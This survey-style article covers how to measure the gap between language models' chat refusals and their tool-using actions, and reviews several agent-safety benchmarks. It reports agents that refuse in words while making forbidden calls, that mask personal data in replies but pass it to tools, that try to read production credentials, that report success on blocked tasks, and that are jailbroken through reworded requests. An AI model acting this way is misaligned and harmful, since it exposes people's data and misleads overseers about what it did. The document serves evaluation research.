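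Finally, the test needs permitted requests, such as the $80 refund. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) points out that a model can avoid forbidden calls by never calling a tool. Bonás and colleagues used permitted requests to check that models could do the work, which they completed in 82.8% of 3,300 trials. Cartagena and Teixeira used them to check the verifier, which wrongly reported a forbidden call in 3.8% of 3,887 runs.

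The tester also has to decide how to treat runs that crash or produce a garbled tool call. Counting them as refusals would make an incompetent model look obedient. Bonás and colleagues excluded such runs, which made little difference because there were only 32 among 194,400. With a small model that often writes invalid calls, excluding them could remove a large part of the test, so the tester should report how many there were.

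### The two-by-two table

Each matched pair has one of four outcomes. The model obeys in both versions, only in the answer, only in the action, or in neither. In an invented test with 200 pairs, the results might be:

| | Obeys in the action | Breaks the rule in the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Obeys in the answer** | 110 | 80 | 190 |
| **Breaks the rule in the answer** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Total** | 114 | 86 | 200 |

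The answer score is 190/200, or 95%, and the action score is 114/200, or 57%. The gap is therefore 38 points.

The 110 pairs in which the model obeyed both times count towards both scores, so they cancel out when the tester subtracts one score from the other:

gap = (share obeyed only in the answer) − (share obeyed only in the action)

Here that is 40% − 2% = 38 points. By this formula, a model can have a gap of zero even if it often behaves differently in the two versions. Suppose a second model obeys both times in 150 pairs, only in the answer in 20, only in the action in 20, and in neither in 10. Both of its scores are 170/200, or 85%, so its gap is zero, but its answer and action disagree in 40 of the 200 pairs.

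This disagreement may be systematic. For example, when goods arrive broken, the model might promise to respect the limit and then pay anyway, while for late deliveries it might offer to pay and then ask a manager. A shop that knew only the two scores would miss both problems. The disagreement may also be due to chance. If the model obeyed any request 85% of the time at random, with or without tools, about 25 of the 200 pairs would fall into each of the two disagreeing cells.

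Repeated runs can distinguish these explanations. If the same requests fall in the same cell every time, the disagreement is systematic. With repeated runs, it is also better to calculate two obedience rates for each request, one for answers and one for actions, because matching the first answer with the first action is arbitrary. If the model obeys in four of five answers to a request and in two of five tasks, the gap for that request is 80% − 40%, or 40 percentage points. The overall gap is the average across requests.

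### Other measures of disagreement

Researchers have used the four cells to define several other measures. Cartagena and Teixeira's GAP rate is the share of all runs in which the model refuses in its text, reveals none of the test's planted personal data there, and still makes a forbidden call. Gupta and colleagues' conditioned divergence is the share of the requests refused in chat for which the model makes a forbidden call in the matched task. Li and colleagues' directional gap is the share of tasks in which the model judges correctly which tools it needs but uses the wrong ones, minus the share in which it judges wrongly but acts correctly.

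The table applies all three formulas to the two invented models, treating a refusal or a correct judgement as an obedient answer.

| Measure | Calculation | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | (answer only − action only) ÷ all pairs | 38 points | 0 points |
| GAP rate | answer only ÷ all pairs | 40% | 10% |
| Conditioned divergence | answer only ÷ (both + answer only) | 42.1% | 11.8% |
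| Directional gap | (answer only − action only) ÷ all pairs | 38 points | 0 points |
| Total disagreement | (answer only + action only) ÷ all pairs | 42% | 20% |

The GAP rate counts a breach only when the model also refused the request in words. A model that agrees to every forbidden request and carries it out therefore has a GAP rate of 0%, and Cartagena and Teixeira warn against reading a low rate as a sign of safety.

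Conditioned divergence counts only the requests that the model refused in chat. If a model refuses ten of 200 requests and makes a forbidden call in one of those ten, its conditioned divergence is 10%, even if it carries out the other 190. Gupta and colleagues argue that a model's refusal rate cannot inflate or deflate the measure. This is true of the arithmetic, but the refusal rate still affects which requests count. A model that refuses only the most shocking requests is measured on those alone, so two models' figures may be based on quite different requests.

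Chance affects conditioned divergence too. A model that obeys at random 85% of the time, with or without tools, would have a conditioned divergence of about 15% and no gap. To measure how much divergence chance produces, a tester can ask the same chat question twice and count how often the model refuses the first time but not the second. Only divergence above that baseline is evidence that tools make a difference.

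The directional gap is calculated in the same way as the ordinary gap, so it also hides disagreements that cancel out. It can be zero even when a model fails almost every task. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had a directional gap of exactly zero on tasks that needed tools for some parts but not others. It was right only in its judgement on 4.89% of these tasks, right only in its actions on another 4.89%, and wrong in both on 89.40%.

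No single measure can replace the table. The four counts take up little more space than one percentage, and readers can use them to calculate any of these measures.

### What two separate scores can reveal

Many published tests report only the two scores, without the four cells. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that readers can learn very little from such scores. They give the example of a model that refuses 60% of requests and completes the harmful task in 80%. They suggest that the overlap, meaning runs in which the model refuses and does the harm anyway, could be almost zero or almost total.

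That is wrong if both figures are shares of the same runs. In 100 runs, the model completes the harmful task in 80 and refuses in 60. It doesn't complete the task in the other 20 runs, so at most 20 refusals can be real. The model therefore refuses and still completes the task in at least 40 runs and at most 60, which means that between two-thirds and all of its refusals are false.

If a model refuses in a share *r* of runs and does the harm in a share *h*, the overlap is at least *r* + *h* − 100% (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of the two shares. The overlap can be near zero only when the shares add up to about 100% or less, such as 60% and 40%.

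The same calculation works for matched pairs. The first invented model obeys in 95% of answers and breaks the rule in 43% of actions, so in 38% to 43% of pairs it must obey in the answer but not in the action. The true figure is 40%. For the second model, which obeys in 85% of answers and breaks the rule in 15% of actions, the range is 0% to 15%. Cartagena and Teixeira's broader point therefore holds in some cases. When the answer score is very high, the two scores almost determine the overlap, but otherwise the tester needs to publish the table.

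### Testing whether a gap is real

A gap in a sample of 200 pairs may be partly luck. The usual test for paired yes-or-no results, McNemar's test, uses only the pairs that disagree, because the others do not affect the gap. If the model is equally obedient in both versions, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* pairs obeyed only in the answer and *c* obeyed only in the action, the test calculates:

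z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

For the first invented model, z is 76 ÷ √84, or 8.3, and for the second it is zero. If there were no real difference, z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the first model's gap.

When few pairs disagree, the choice of test version matters. Suppose eight pairs disagree, seven in one direction and one in the other. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance in 18 of 256 cases, so the exact version of the test gives a p-value of 0.070, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A variant called mid-p subtracts the probability of the observed split, which is 8/256, and gives 0.039. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) use a medical example with these numbers in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*. They compared several versions of the test in 9,595 scenarios and found that the exact version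 was far too cautious, while mid-p's false alarm rate never exceeded 5%.

They advise against both the exact version and a common continuity-corrected version of the formula above. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, uses the exact version when fewer than 25 pairs disagree and the corrected one otherwise. Testers who use its McNemar test are therefore unlikely to report a gap that isn't there, but may miss a real one. The library also calculates a confidence interval for the difference, which is more useful than a p-value because it shows how large the gap might be.

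A simple 95% interval for the gap, with *N* pairs in total, is:

gap ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ N) ÷ N

The first model's measured gap is 38 points, give or take 7.3, so the true gap is probably between about 31 and 45 points. The second model's interval runs from −6.2 to 6.2 points, so any gap is likely to be small, but a tester can't conclude that there is none.

These formulas assume that the pairs are independent. If the 200 pairs are really 40 requests with five runs each, the interval is too narrow. In the extreme case, where all five runs of a request always have the same outcome, the test has only 40 independent pairs, and the first model's interval widens from ±7.3 to about ±16. The tester can account for this with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data and recalculates the gap. It should draw whole requests, each with all its runs, rather than single runs. Gupta and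 colleagues did something similar by drawing whole groups of related prompts. Cartagena and Teixeira treated repeated runs as independent, but they also repeated the analysis with one run per configuration, and 13 of the 16 significant differences between system prompts remained significant.

Testing many models also makes false alarms more likely. Eighteen comparisons at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm even if nothing differs. Cartagena and Teixeira made 18 such comparisons, so they lowered the threshold for each to 0.05/18, or about 0.0028. For tests that rank several models on the same questions, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) presents a single statistical model that handles any number of models and accounts for groups of related questions.

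### Comparing one answer with a long run

A written answer usually gives the model one chance to break a rule, while a run of 50 steps may give it 50. If the model complies with probability 0.99 at each step and the steps are independent, the share of runs without any breach is:

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

If an agent complies with an instruction 99% of the time at each step, and steps fail independently, only about 61% of 50-step runs have no violations. At 95% compliance per step, only about 8% do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) notes that even with 99% reliability per step, fewer than half of runs are free of errors once they reach 69 steps.

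This model follows instructions exactly as often in each decision as in each answer. Comparing its 99% answer score with its 61% share of clean runs would still give a gap of 38 points, the same as the first invented model's.

But real steps are rarely independent, so the true share of clean runs can be much higher than this calculation suggests. Suppose a tester watches 100 runs of 50 steps each and finds 50 breaches, or 1% of the steps. There are 50 clean runs if every breach falls in a different run, but 99 if they all fall in the same one. Breaches often cluster. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) found that once an agent makes one tool call off the usual path, its next call is more likely to be off it too.

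*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) found a large difference of this kind in a test of long software workflows. GPT-5.5 completed 94.9% of individual subtasks, so it would be expected to complete about 35% of 20-subtask chains if the subtasks were independent. It completed 72.7%. This is partly because a model that succeeds early in a workflow also tends to succeed later, and partly because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step in a long chain. The test measured task success rather than obedience, but a tester who multiplies obedience rates can make the same mistake of assuming independence.

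The calculation can also be too optimistic if the tester measures compliance early in a run and it later declines. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) found that agents' reliability falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if each step failed independently. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026), models increasingly broke prohibitions as a conversation went on but continued to carry out required actions. The decline can be sudden. *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026) reports that when users pressed Gemini Flash-Lite, the share of runs with poor adherence rose from 42.1% at the first turn to 78.9% at the second, then only to 86.8% by the fifth.

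To allow for such changes, Wang, Wen and colleagues replace the constant rate with a separate risk for each step. Applied to breaches, this is the chance that the first breach happens at that step, given that none has happened before:

share of clean runs = (1 − risk at step 1) × (1 − risk at step 2) × … × (1 − risk at the last step)

If the risk of a breach is 1% at each of the first 25 steps and 3% at each of the next 25, only about 36% of runs finish without a breach. This formula doesn't assume that the steps are independent, but the later risks are harder to estimate because fewer runs reach those steps without a breach, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

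The fairest comparison is between one answer and one decision. In the refund example, the tester can copy the conversation up to the point where the customer asks for $180. The model gets one copy with its tools, and a second copy without tools but with a question about what it would do next. Both copies contain the same angry messages and order record. For the main comparison, the tester should use the first such decision in each run, since the agent's later actions may depend on how it handled that one.

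If the tester scores whole runs, the written test should be equally demanding. For a run with 50 decisions, the tester can ask 50 matching questions and count the set as passed only if every answer complies. A model that complies on each question 99% of the time, independently of the others, would pass about 61% of these sets.

Either way, the tester should leave out steps where the rule did not apply, as OctoBench and AgentIF do with their checks. *RF-Agent* (2026), a study of an agent that searches for radio signals, also left out cases where the agent no longer had the resources to follow the rule.

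Rates per step can also mislead when some runs end early. *MetaAct* (2026) tested agents in a simulated science laboratory. The agent without enforced constraints often made a mistake that ended the run within a step or two, so it took only 220 actions in 20 runs, while versions with enforced constraints took 625. If each had broken one rule in every run, the breach rate would have been 9.1% of actions for the first and 3.2% for the second. The study therefore used the share of runs with a breach as its main measure. For a refund agent, the tester should report that share, the number of decisions in each run and the breach rate per decision.

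## What tests of forbidden requests found

Most of the direct evidence on the gap between answers and actions comes from requests that a model ought to refuse, such as opening a patient's file without permission. The model follows the rule in its answer if it declines, and in its actions if it makes no forbidden tool call. The rule often isn't in the prompt. Developers train models to refuse such requests, and testers check whether the models still follow that training when they have tools.

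### Browser agents in 2024

In *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser and matched each with a similar request for an ordinary chatbot. Several later studies build on this comparison. For example, the chat version might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version would also give an address to send the email to. The researchers built 40 imitation websites so that most of the tasks could not affect real people, and they watched the agents during the rest.

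OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful tasks as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent, although the researchers did not try to trick it. When people reworded the requests to get past its refusals, the agent attempted 98 of the 100. An agent based on o1-preview, a stronger model at the time, attempted 63. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a similar result from another team, whose web agent did not refuse 46.6% of malicious tasks, although the same model refused all of them on its own.

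The 62-point difference is large, but it can't be attributed to tools alone, because the browser requests were more specific than the chat requests and the agent ran in a harness with its own prompt.

### The GAP benchmark

Cartagena and Teixeira designed the GAP benchmark to count runs in which a model makes a forbidden tool call and then refuses in its final message. In February 2026, they tested six leading models in six fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and IT infrastructure. The model played an assistant, for example in a school office or on a clinical trial, with four or five simulated tools that returned invented personal data. Of the 17,420 runs, 13,533 contained a forbidden request and 3,887 a permitted one. Some of the forbidden requests were plain, while others added a false identity, a claim of authority or an emergency.

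The researchers used three system prompts. The neutral prompt told the model to use its tools to help with the user's request. The safety prompt also told the model to check that each action was authorised, not to access sensitive personal data without explicit permission, and to explain any refusal. The third prompt encouraged the model to call tools proactively.

Only the safety prompt gave the model an explicit rule. Under the neutral prompt, the model had to work out from the tools' descriptions, which mentioned sensitive data, that it should not use the tools. The results under the neutral prompt therefore measure caution learned in training more than obedience to an instruction.

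The table shows each model's action score under each prompt. The last column shows how often the model made a forbidden call under the safety prompt and also refused in its final message.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt | Acted and refused, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% | 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% | 7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% | 6% |
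| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% | 4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% | 7% |

The safety prompt raised every model's score by 15 to 42 points. Even with that prompt, every model except Claude made a forbidden call in at least 27% of runs. Scores also varied by field. Under the neutral prompt, the average was 56% in employment but 20% in education, and Claude's score ranged from 98% in employment to 49% in IT infrastructure.

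Much of Claude's lead comes from runs in which it called no tools, which made up 74% of its runs under the neutral prompt. When it made at least one call, it avoided forbidden ones only 24% of the time, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mainly avoids tools and is no better than the others at following policy. That conclusion is probably too harsh, because making no call is often the right response to a forbidden request, and leaving out those runs removes many of Claude's best decisions. Judging it fairly would require knowing whether Claude also avoids tools when a request is permitted, but the researchers used their permitted requests only to check the verifier.

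The prompt that encouraged tool use raised DeepSeek's action score from 21% to 50% because it made DeepSeek call tools less. The average number of calls per run fell from 3.4 to 1.8, and the share of runs without any calls rose from 7% to 35%. In runs with at least one call, the score rose only from 14% to 22%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why the prompt reduced tool calls.

### Runs in which the model acted and refused

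Under the safety prompt, the six models together made a forbidden call and then refused in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. They made one forbidden call in 167 of these runs and two in the other 52. Nearly half of these runs came from law, where words such as "privilege" and "confidentiality" often led to a refusal in the text but did not prevent the call.

These cases are a minority of the failures. Under the safety prompt, the model ended with a refusal in about one in seven of the runs where it made a forbidden call. In the rest, it broke the rule without claiming to have kept it.

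For a company that relies on refusals as a sign of safety, the share of refusals that are false is more useful. With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs but had made a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79.3%, compared with 7.2% for Claude. With the safety prompt, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

In some runs, GPT-5.2 replaced personal data with "[REDACTED]" in its reply but put the real values, such as social security numbers, into its tool calls. In one run, Claude identified a user's attempt to manipulate it and decided not to comply. It then reasoned that the tools' own access controls would stop anything improper, and tried to read four production credentials. The harness blocked those calls, but would not have blocked them in most other runs.

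An agent that refuses after making a tool call can be honest, because it may be declining to share what it found. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this but argue that the lookup itself already breaks the rule. They are right if the rule forbids access, as their safety prompt does, but an agent that looks something up and then withholds it has obeyed a rule that only forbids disclosure.

### What blocking could and could not change

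The researchers ran every request in three setups. One had no monitoring, another silently recorded forbidden calls, and the third blocked them and removed personal data from the tools' results. Under the neutral prompt, blocking reduced the share of runs in which a model made a forbidden call and revealed personal data in its reply. The reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude to 31 for GLM. But blocking did not detectably change how often models attempted forbidden calls.

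Cartagena and Teixeira describe this as the absence of a detectable deterrent, and note that the test could have missed an effect smaller than 10 to 13 points. A more basic problem is that blocking could not improve the action score, because the model got no information about the block until the harness rejected a call, and by then the run already counted as a violation. A deterrent effect could appear only in what the model did after the first rejection, which Cartagena and Teixeira leave to future work. They mention that some models stopped at that point, while others tried different tools or reported success on blocked tasks.

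Blocking may also have increased the number of runs counted as both acting and refusing. After a rejected call, an agent may truthfully write that it cannot provide the data, and a verifier may classify this as a refusal. The published rates imply about 1,000 runs with both a forbidden call and a refusal across the three prompts, but Cartagena and Teixeira's analysis of the two setups without blocking covers only 511. So about half of the cases seem to come from the setup with blocking, which made up a third of the runs. Among runs with a forbidden call, about 20% ended in a refusal when the harness blocked calls, compared with 10% when it did not. The 219 cases under the safety prompt come from all three setups, so some of them are probably honest reports of a blocked call.

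### Refusing and calling in the same turn

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, largely avoid this problem by looking for a refusal in the same turn as the tool call, before the model has seen any result. They gave seven small open models a tool for fetching web pages and 296 harmful requests, each with a web address. The requests were plain, and the models could choose not to use the tool. Of the calls they made, 33.6% came with a written refusal. The share ranged from zero for Mistral-7B to 46.6% for Mistral-Nemo-12B.

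In this test, an average of 74.5% of the responses that followed a web page fetch were harmful. Fetching a page is itself less serious than opening a patient's file, and it may be legitimate if the agent is checking the page for a moderator.

The study also shows that an agent can do harm without using a tool. Mistral-7B fetched the page for only 7.8% of the harmful requests, so an action score based on tool calls would rank it as the safest of the seven models. But it gave harmful answers from memory to another 59.5% of the requests. In total, it responded harmfully to 67.2%, more than four of the other six models.

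Nawal and colleagues also asked the models to summarise the same pages, a permitted task that shows whether a model avoids the tool in general. The open models fetched the page for 95% to 100% of these requests. Three closed models, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, fetched it for 93% to 99% of them but for only 21% to 44% of the harmful requests, so they do not simply avoid the tool. The researchers did not measure how often these three refused in words while still calling the tool.

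In June 2026, Yu, Carroll and Bentley presented *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They also found that agents, across several models, wrote refusals that matched the policy while proposing unsafe tool calls. Some of the proposals came after the refusal, and blocking the calls from running did not always stop agents from proposing them. If this is common, monitoring software should keep watching an agent after it refuses.

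### A transfer limit with and without tools

In all of these later tests, the refusal and the call come from the same run. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the same three researchers, Yu, Carroll and Bentley, posed each request separately with and without tools. Under a rule much like the refund cap, their simulated bank allows no transfer above $1,000 and forbids splitting a larger payment to get around the limit.

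The researchers gave two open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, the same requests in three setups: without tools, with tools but no blocking, and with both tools and blocking. Some requests were plain. Others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required arithmetic, claimed administrative authority or described an emergency. The table shows how often each model broke the rule, with the two tool setups combined.

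| Type of request | Llama, text only | Llama, with tools | Mistral, text only | Mistral, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama never broke the rule in text, so a text-only test would have missed all its violations. When it acted, its violation rate ranged from 12% for emergencies to 85% for internal adjustments. The rate for emergencies is surprisingly low compared with the 63% for plain requests, since an emergency might be expected to add pressure.

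Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that both models complied perfectly in text, but in their results Mistral sometimes broke the rule in text. For emergencies, it broke the rule equally often with and without tools, and for plain requests it never did. Yu and colleagues attribute its violations in text mainly to misreading the rule. They think tools generally make violations more likely, but Mistral's results show that this depends on the model and the request.

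The results do not support a second claim in the paper, that guardrails hid about half of the unsafe attempts. For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report violations in 82% of runs with blocking and 41% without it. The 41% comes from runs in which the harness blocked nothing, so blocking cannot have hidden any attempts there.

The violation rates with and without blocking may be the same. Each setup had 50 arithmetic requests, so a rate of 41% would mean 20.5 violations, which is impossible. If the figure instead means 41 violations out of all 100 runs with tools, the rate without blocking was 41 out of 50, or 82%, the same as with blocking. This would also match the combined rate of 82% in the table.

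In the paper's main example, a user asks for a $2,000 transfer and describes it as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refuses. With tools and no blocking, it makes two transfers of $1,000, and with blocking it attempts the full $2,000. Its first call should have been the same in both tool setups, because Yu and colleagues say that the model received the same information in both and they had turned off random variation in its output. Either the prompts differed or the output still varied.

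None of this explains Llama's change from no violations in text to 85% with tools. The result still covers only one banking task and two models that were already old in 2026. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* that the design has no condition where the model can see the tools but must answer in conversation, so it cannot separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to act with it.

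### Matched requests in four fields

Gupta and colleagues ran a broader test that gave each model 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Code checked the model's tool calls against 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected health information or placing a trade without the required approval.

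Conditioned divergence, which counts only the requests a model refused in chat, ranged from 10% to 52% with ordinary wording. The margin of error was up to nine points. The table also includes the ordinary gap and the rate of forbidden calls for requests the model did not refuse in chat, both calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Refused in chat | Forbidden call with tools | Conditioned divergence | Forbidden call if not refused in chat | Gap |
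|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% | 30 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% | 5 points |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% | −20 points |
| Mistral-7B | 43% | 35% | 29% | 41% | −21 points |
| Command R7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% | −22 points |

The gap is negative for three of the five models, meaning that they obeyed more often with tools than in chat. Even so, every model made forbidden calls for some requests it had refused in chat. Gemma, for example, refused 63% of the chat requests but avoided forbidden calls in 83% of the tasks. A company could conclude that Gemma became less safe with tools if it read only the conditioned divergence, or safer if it read only the gap.

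The chat and tool scores use different standards, so the negative gaps are not good evidence that tools make models safer. In chat, a model counts as obeying only if it refuses, while with tools it counts as obeying as long as it makes no forbidden call, even if it does nothing or writes something harmful.

Command R7B had the lowest conditioned divergence, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was forbidden. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. Its low divergence is therefore weak evidence that it can tell permitted calls from forbidden ones. A company that pushed it harder to use tools might see many more violations.

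Gupta and colleagues conclude that text refusal does not predict safe tool use. This is largely true when comparing models. Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat, but Qwen's conditioned divergence was more than twice as high. Within each model, however, refusal in chat did partly predict tool use, since all five models made forbidden calls less often for requests they had refused in chat than for those they had not. For Llama, the rates were 23% and 48%.

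Llama's figures are the least certain. Llama made forbidden calls in 29% of cases in the main results, but in 45% to 61% of cases in the study's later experiments on samples of the harmful requests, before the researchers had changed anything inside the model. The other four models' figures stayed much closer to their main results. Llama's true conditioned divergence could therefore be well above 23%.

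Adding pressure raised conditioned divergence for only two of the five models, from 52% to 66% for Qwen and from 29% to 35% for Mistral. A system prompt with safety instructions had a larger effect on some models. Compared with a neutral prompt, it reduced conditioned divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but barely changed it for Mistral (25% to 23%). As in the GAP benchmark, telling the model what not to do helped but was not a reliable safeguard.

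The study cannot show how much of the divergence comes from the tools and how much from the wording, because only the versions with tools name a specific tool.

### Keeping the original request

Rodríguez and colleagues dealt with part of this problem by keeping the text of each request the same in the chat and tool versions. For this comparison, they used only harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test for agents, that didn't hint at a specific tool. In the chat version, they told the model to answer in ordinary text. In the tool version, they gave it the relevant tools and told it to carry out the request. They wrote each added instruction in three ways and averaged the results so that the outcome wouldn't depend on a single wording.

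All eight open models refused less often in the tool version:

| Model | Refused in chat | Refused with tools |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97.1% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8% | 29.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 67.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1% | 9.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 89.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5% | 45.4% |

Every gap is positive here, unlike in Gupta and colleagues' test. One likely reason is that most of these models refused nearly everything in chat, so their refusal rates could hardly rise with tools. Another is that the tool prompts included an explicit instruction to act, which was less consistently present across the different phrasings in Gupta and colleagues' test. Also, a judge model scored the chat replies, while code checked the tool calls. The drops of 16 to 84 points therefore reflect the instruction to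 act and the change of verifier as well as the addition of tools.

The chat scores were a poor predictor of how the models would compare once they had tools. Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.1-8B scored less than half a point apart in chat but nearly 58 points apart with tools.

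## What tests of ordinary working instructions found

Most of the rules that companies give their agents cover matters unrelated to harm, such as the format of a message, the order of steps, a limit on calls, or when the agent must ask. Most of the main tests of such rules put rules about the reply and rules about tool calls into the same run, rather than posing each rule as both a question and a task, and record how often the agent breaks each kind. If acting makes instructions harder to follow, agents should break the rules about calls more often than the rules about the reply.

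### Nine kinds of instruction

Yang and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions built MultiVerse from simulated versions of 35 services with 809 tools. In 196 of its 396 public tasks, the agent gets a job and instructions, typically three, on how to do it. The researchers split these instructions into 1,046 checks of nine kinds.

| What the instruction concerns | Example | Where a breach appears |
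|---|---|---|
| Values and results | Include the named person among the event's attendees | The call and the records |
| Content and form of the reply | Put the event's title on its own line in the final message | The reply |
| Order and preconditions | Read the meeting transcript before updating the spreadsheet | The sequence of calls |
| Faithfulness to tool results | Take the limit from the written message, not from a voice note the agent cannot open | The reply or the call |
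| Source of information | Name the draft's title or version in the reminder | The call |
| Use of particular tools | Read the text with Docs, not through a Drive export | The calls |
| Asking and assuming | Ask when the teams should bring their robots on stage | The messages to the user |
| Procedure | Do not repeat a call whose result is already known | The calls |
| Missing functions and failures | State that engagement figures are unavailable if none came back | Mostly the reply |

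In August and September 2026, twelve models attempted every task three times under each of five harnesses. Four verifiers scored the attempts:

- A program checks that the final records contain certain required facts, such as exactly one new message to the right group.
- A judge model compares the agent's changes to the records with those in a reference solution, which lets it accept other valid solutions and catch unwanted changes.
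- Where a task has a reference reply, a judge compares the agent's final message with it.
- A judge reads the whole trajectory and decides whether the agent kept each instruction.

An attempt succeeds only if it passes every verifier that applies. Human reviewers agreed with the instruction judge on all 100 attempts they audited. A closer review of 180 individual checks upheld all 90 recorded passes but overturned 11 of the 90 recorded breaches, some because the situation the rule covered had never come up. The breach rates may therefore be slightly too high.

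On average, the models most often broke rules about the content and form of the reply, about asking and assuming, and about procedure. Of these, only the procedural rules concern tool calls alone, and they account for 16 of the 1,046 checks. Even Gemini 3.8 Flash, which did best on both replies and order, failed 3.8% of the reply checks and 1.8% of the order checks. The models also broke the same three kinds of rule most often in the bare loop alone, so the other harnesses' prompts do not explain the pattern.

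One task shows how a model can follow instructions when it acts but not when it answers. A user wants the agent to find an album on a phone, look it up on a music service and send the link to a group planning a party. The message to the group must be a numbered list of exactly two items with the link at the end. The final reply to the user must confirm completion in a single sentence, without a summary of what the agent did. GLM 5.2 found the album, picked the right group and used a tool call to send a correctly formatted list. It then broke the simpler rule for the reply by telling the user how it had found the album, matched it and sent the link. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed the instructions for both the message and the reply.

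The album case also suggests that 30.6%, the share of failed attempts that went wrong only because the agent broke an instruction, leaves out some similar failures. GLM did the job and broke only a rule about its reply, but its summary failed the judge of final messages as well as the judge of instructions, so the attempt isn't counted in that share.

### How the choice of tasks affects the comparison

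MultiVerse's tasks were built to make a model fail rather than sampled from ordinary work, so they cannot show that replies are harder than actions in such work. For each task, the researchers randomly chose GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro as a reference model. An annotator started with a job this model could do and added instructions until it failed. The researchers kept only the tasks that the reference model failed.

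This procedure raises breach rates and can also change which kind of rule looks hardest. For example, an annotator might add a rule about the order of steps, which the model follows. The annotator then demands a one-sentence reply, the model writes three sentences, and the task is ready. Both rules stay in the test, but only the rule about the reply is there because a strong model broke it. The album task was probably made this way. When the annotator guided an agent through the reference solution, the recorded hint reminded it to check how the final response should be phrased.

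The high breach rate for replies therefore shows that annotators could find rules about replies that strong models break. If they chose such rules more often than rules about order, their habits explain part of the difference between the two rates. The filter may also disadvantage the three reference models relative to the other nine. And because the tasks with added instructions differ from those without, the difference in success rates would not measure the effect of the instructions. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both of these limits.

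Nearly all the tasks can be solved, since at least one attempt succeeded on 394 of the 396. An agent that made no calls and gave one fixed reply solved none.

### Limits on calls and limits on replies

A similar pattern appeared in a test that did not select its rules for making a model fail. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, added constraints to 200 existing tool-use tasks, including most types with a 50% chance wherever they fitted the task. The average task has seven types of constraint out of a possible twelve, which fall into four groups:

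- **Resources:** the number of exchanges, the total number of tool calls, and the number of calls to a particular tool.
- **Behaviour:** which calls must come first, which must go together, and how many may run at once.
- **Tools:** which tools and inputs exist, which inputs are required, and what type of value each takes.
- **Response:** the length, format and required content of the final answer.

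A program checked every step and reported any broken constraints to the model. Each of the nine models broke at least one constraint in more than half of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.8%. The models most often broke constraints on resources and on the response, particularly the limit on total calls and the requirements for the answer's content. Invented tools, missing inputs and wrong types were less common.

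One of the two worst groups concerns actions and the other concerns answers, and Ye and colleagues suggest a separate cause for each. Training that rewards finishing a task by trial and error may teach models to ignore limits on tool calls. Models also tend to summarise tool results in their final answer, which drops details the user had asked for. Neither explanation involves a general difference between writing and acting.

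The ranking of the four groups depends on how tight each limit is. A limit of eight calls is easier to keep when the task needs four calls than when it needs all eight. The researchers used a model to write the constraints around a sample solution that still contained some false starts. Constraints on behaviour also appear in fewer tasks than the other kinds.

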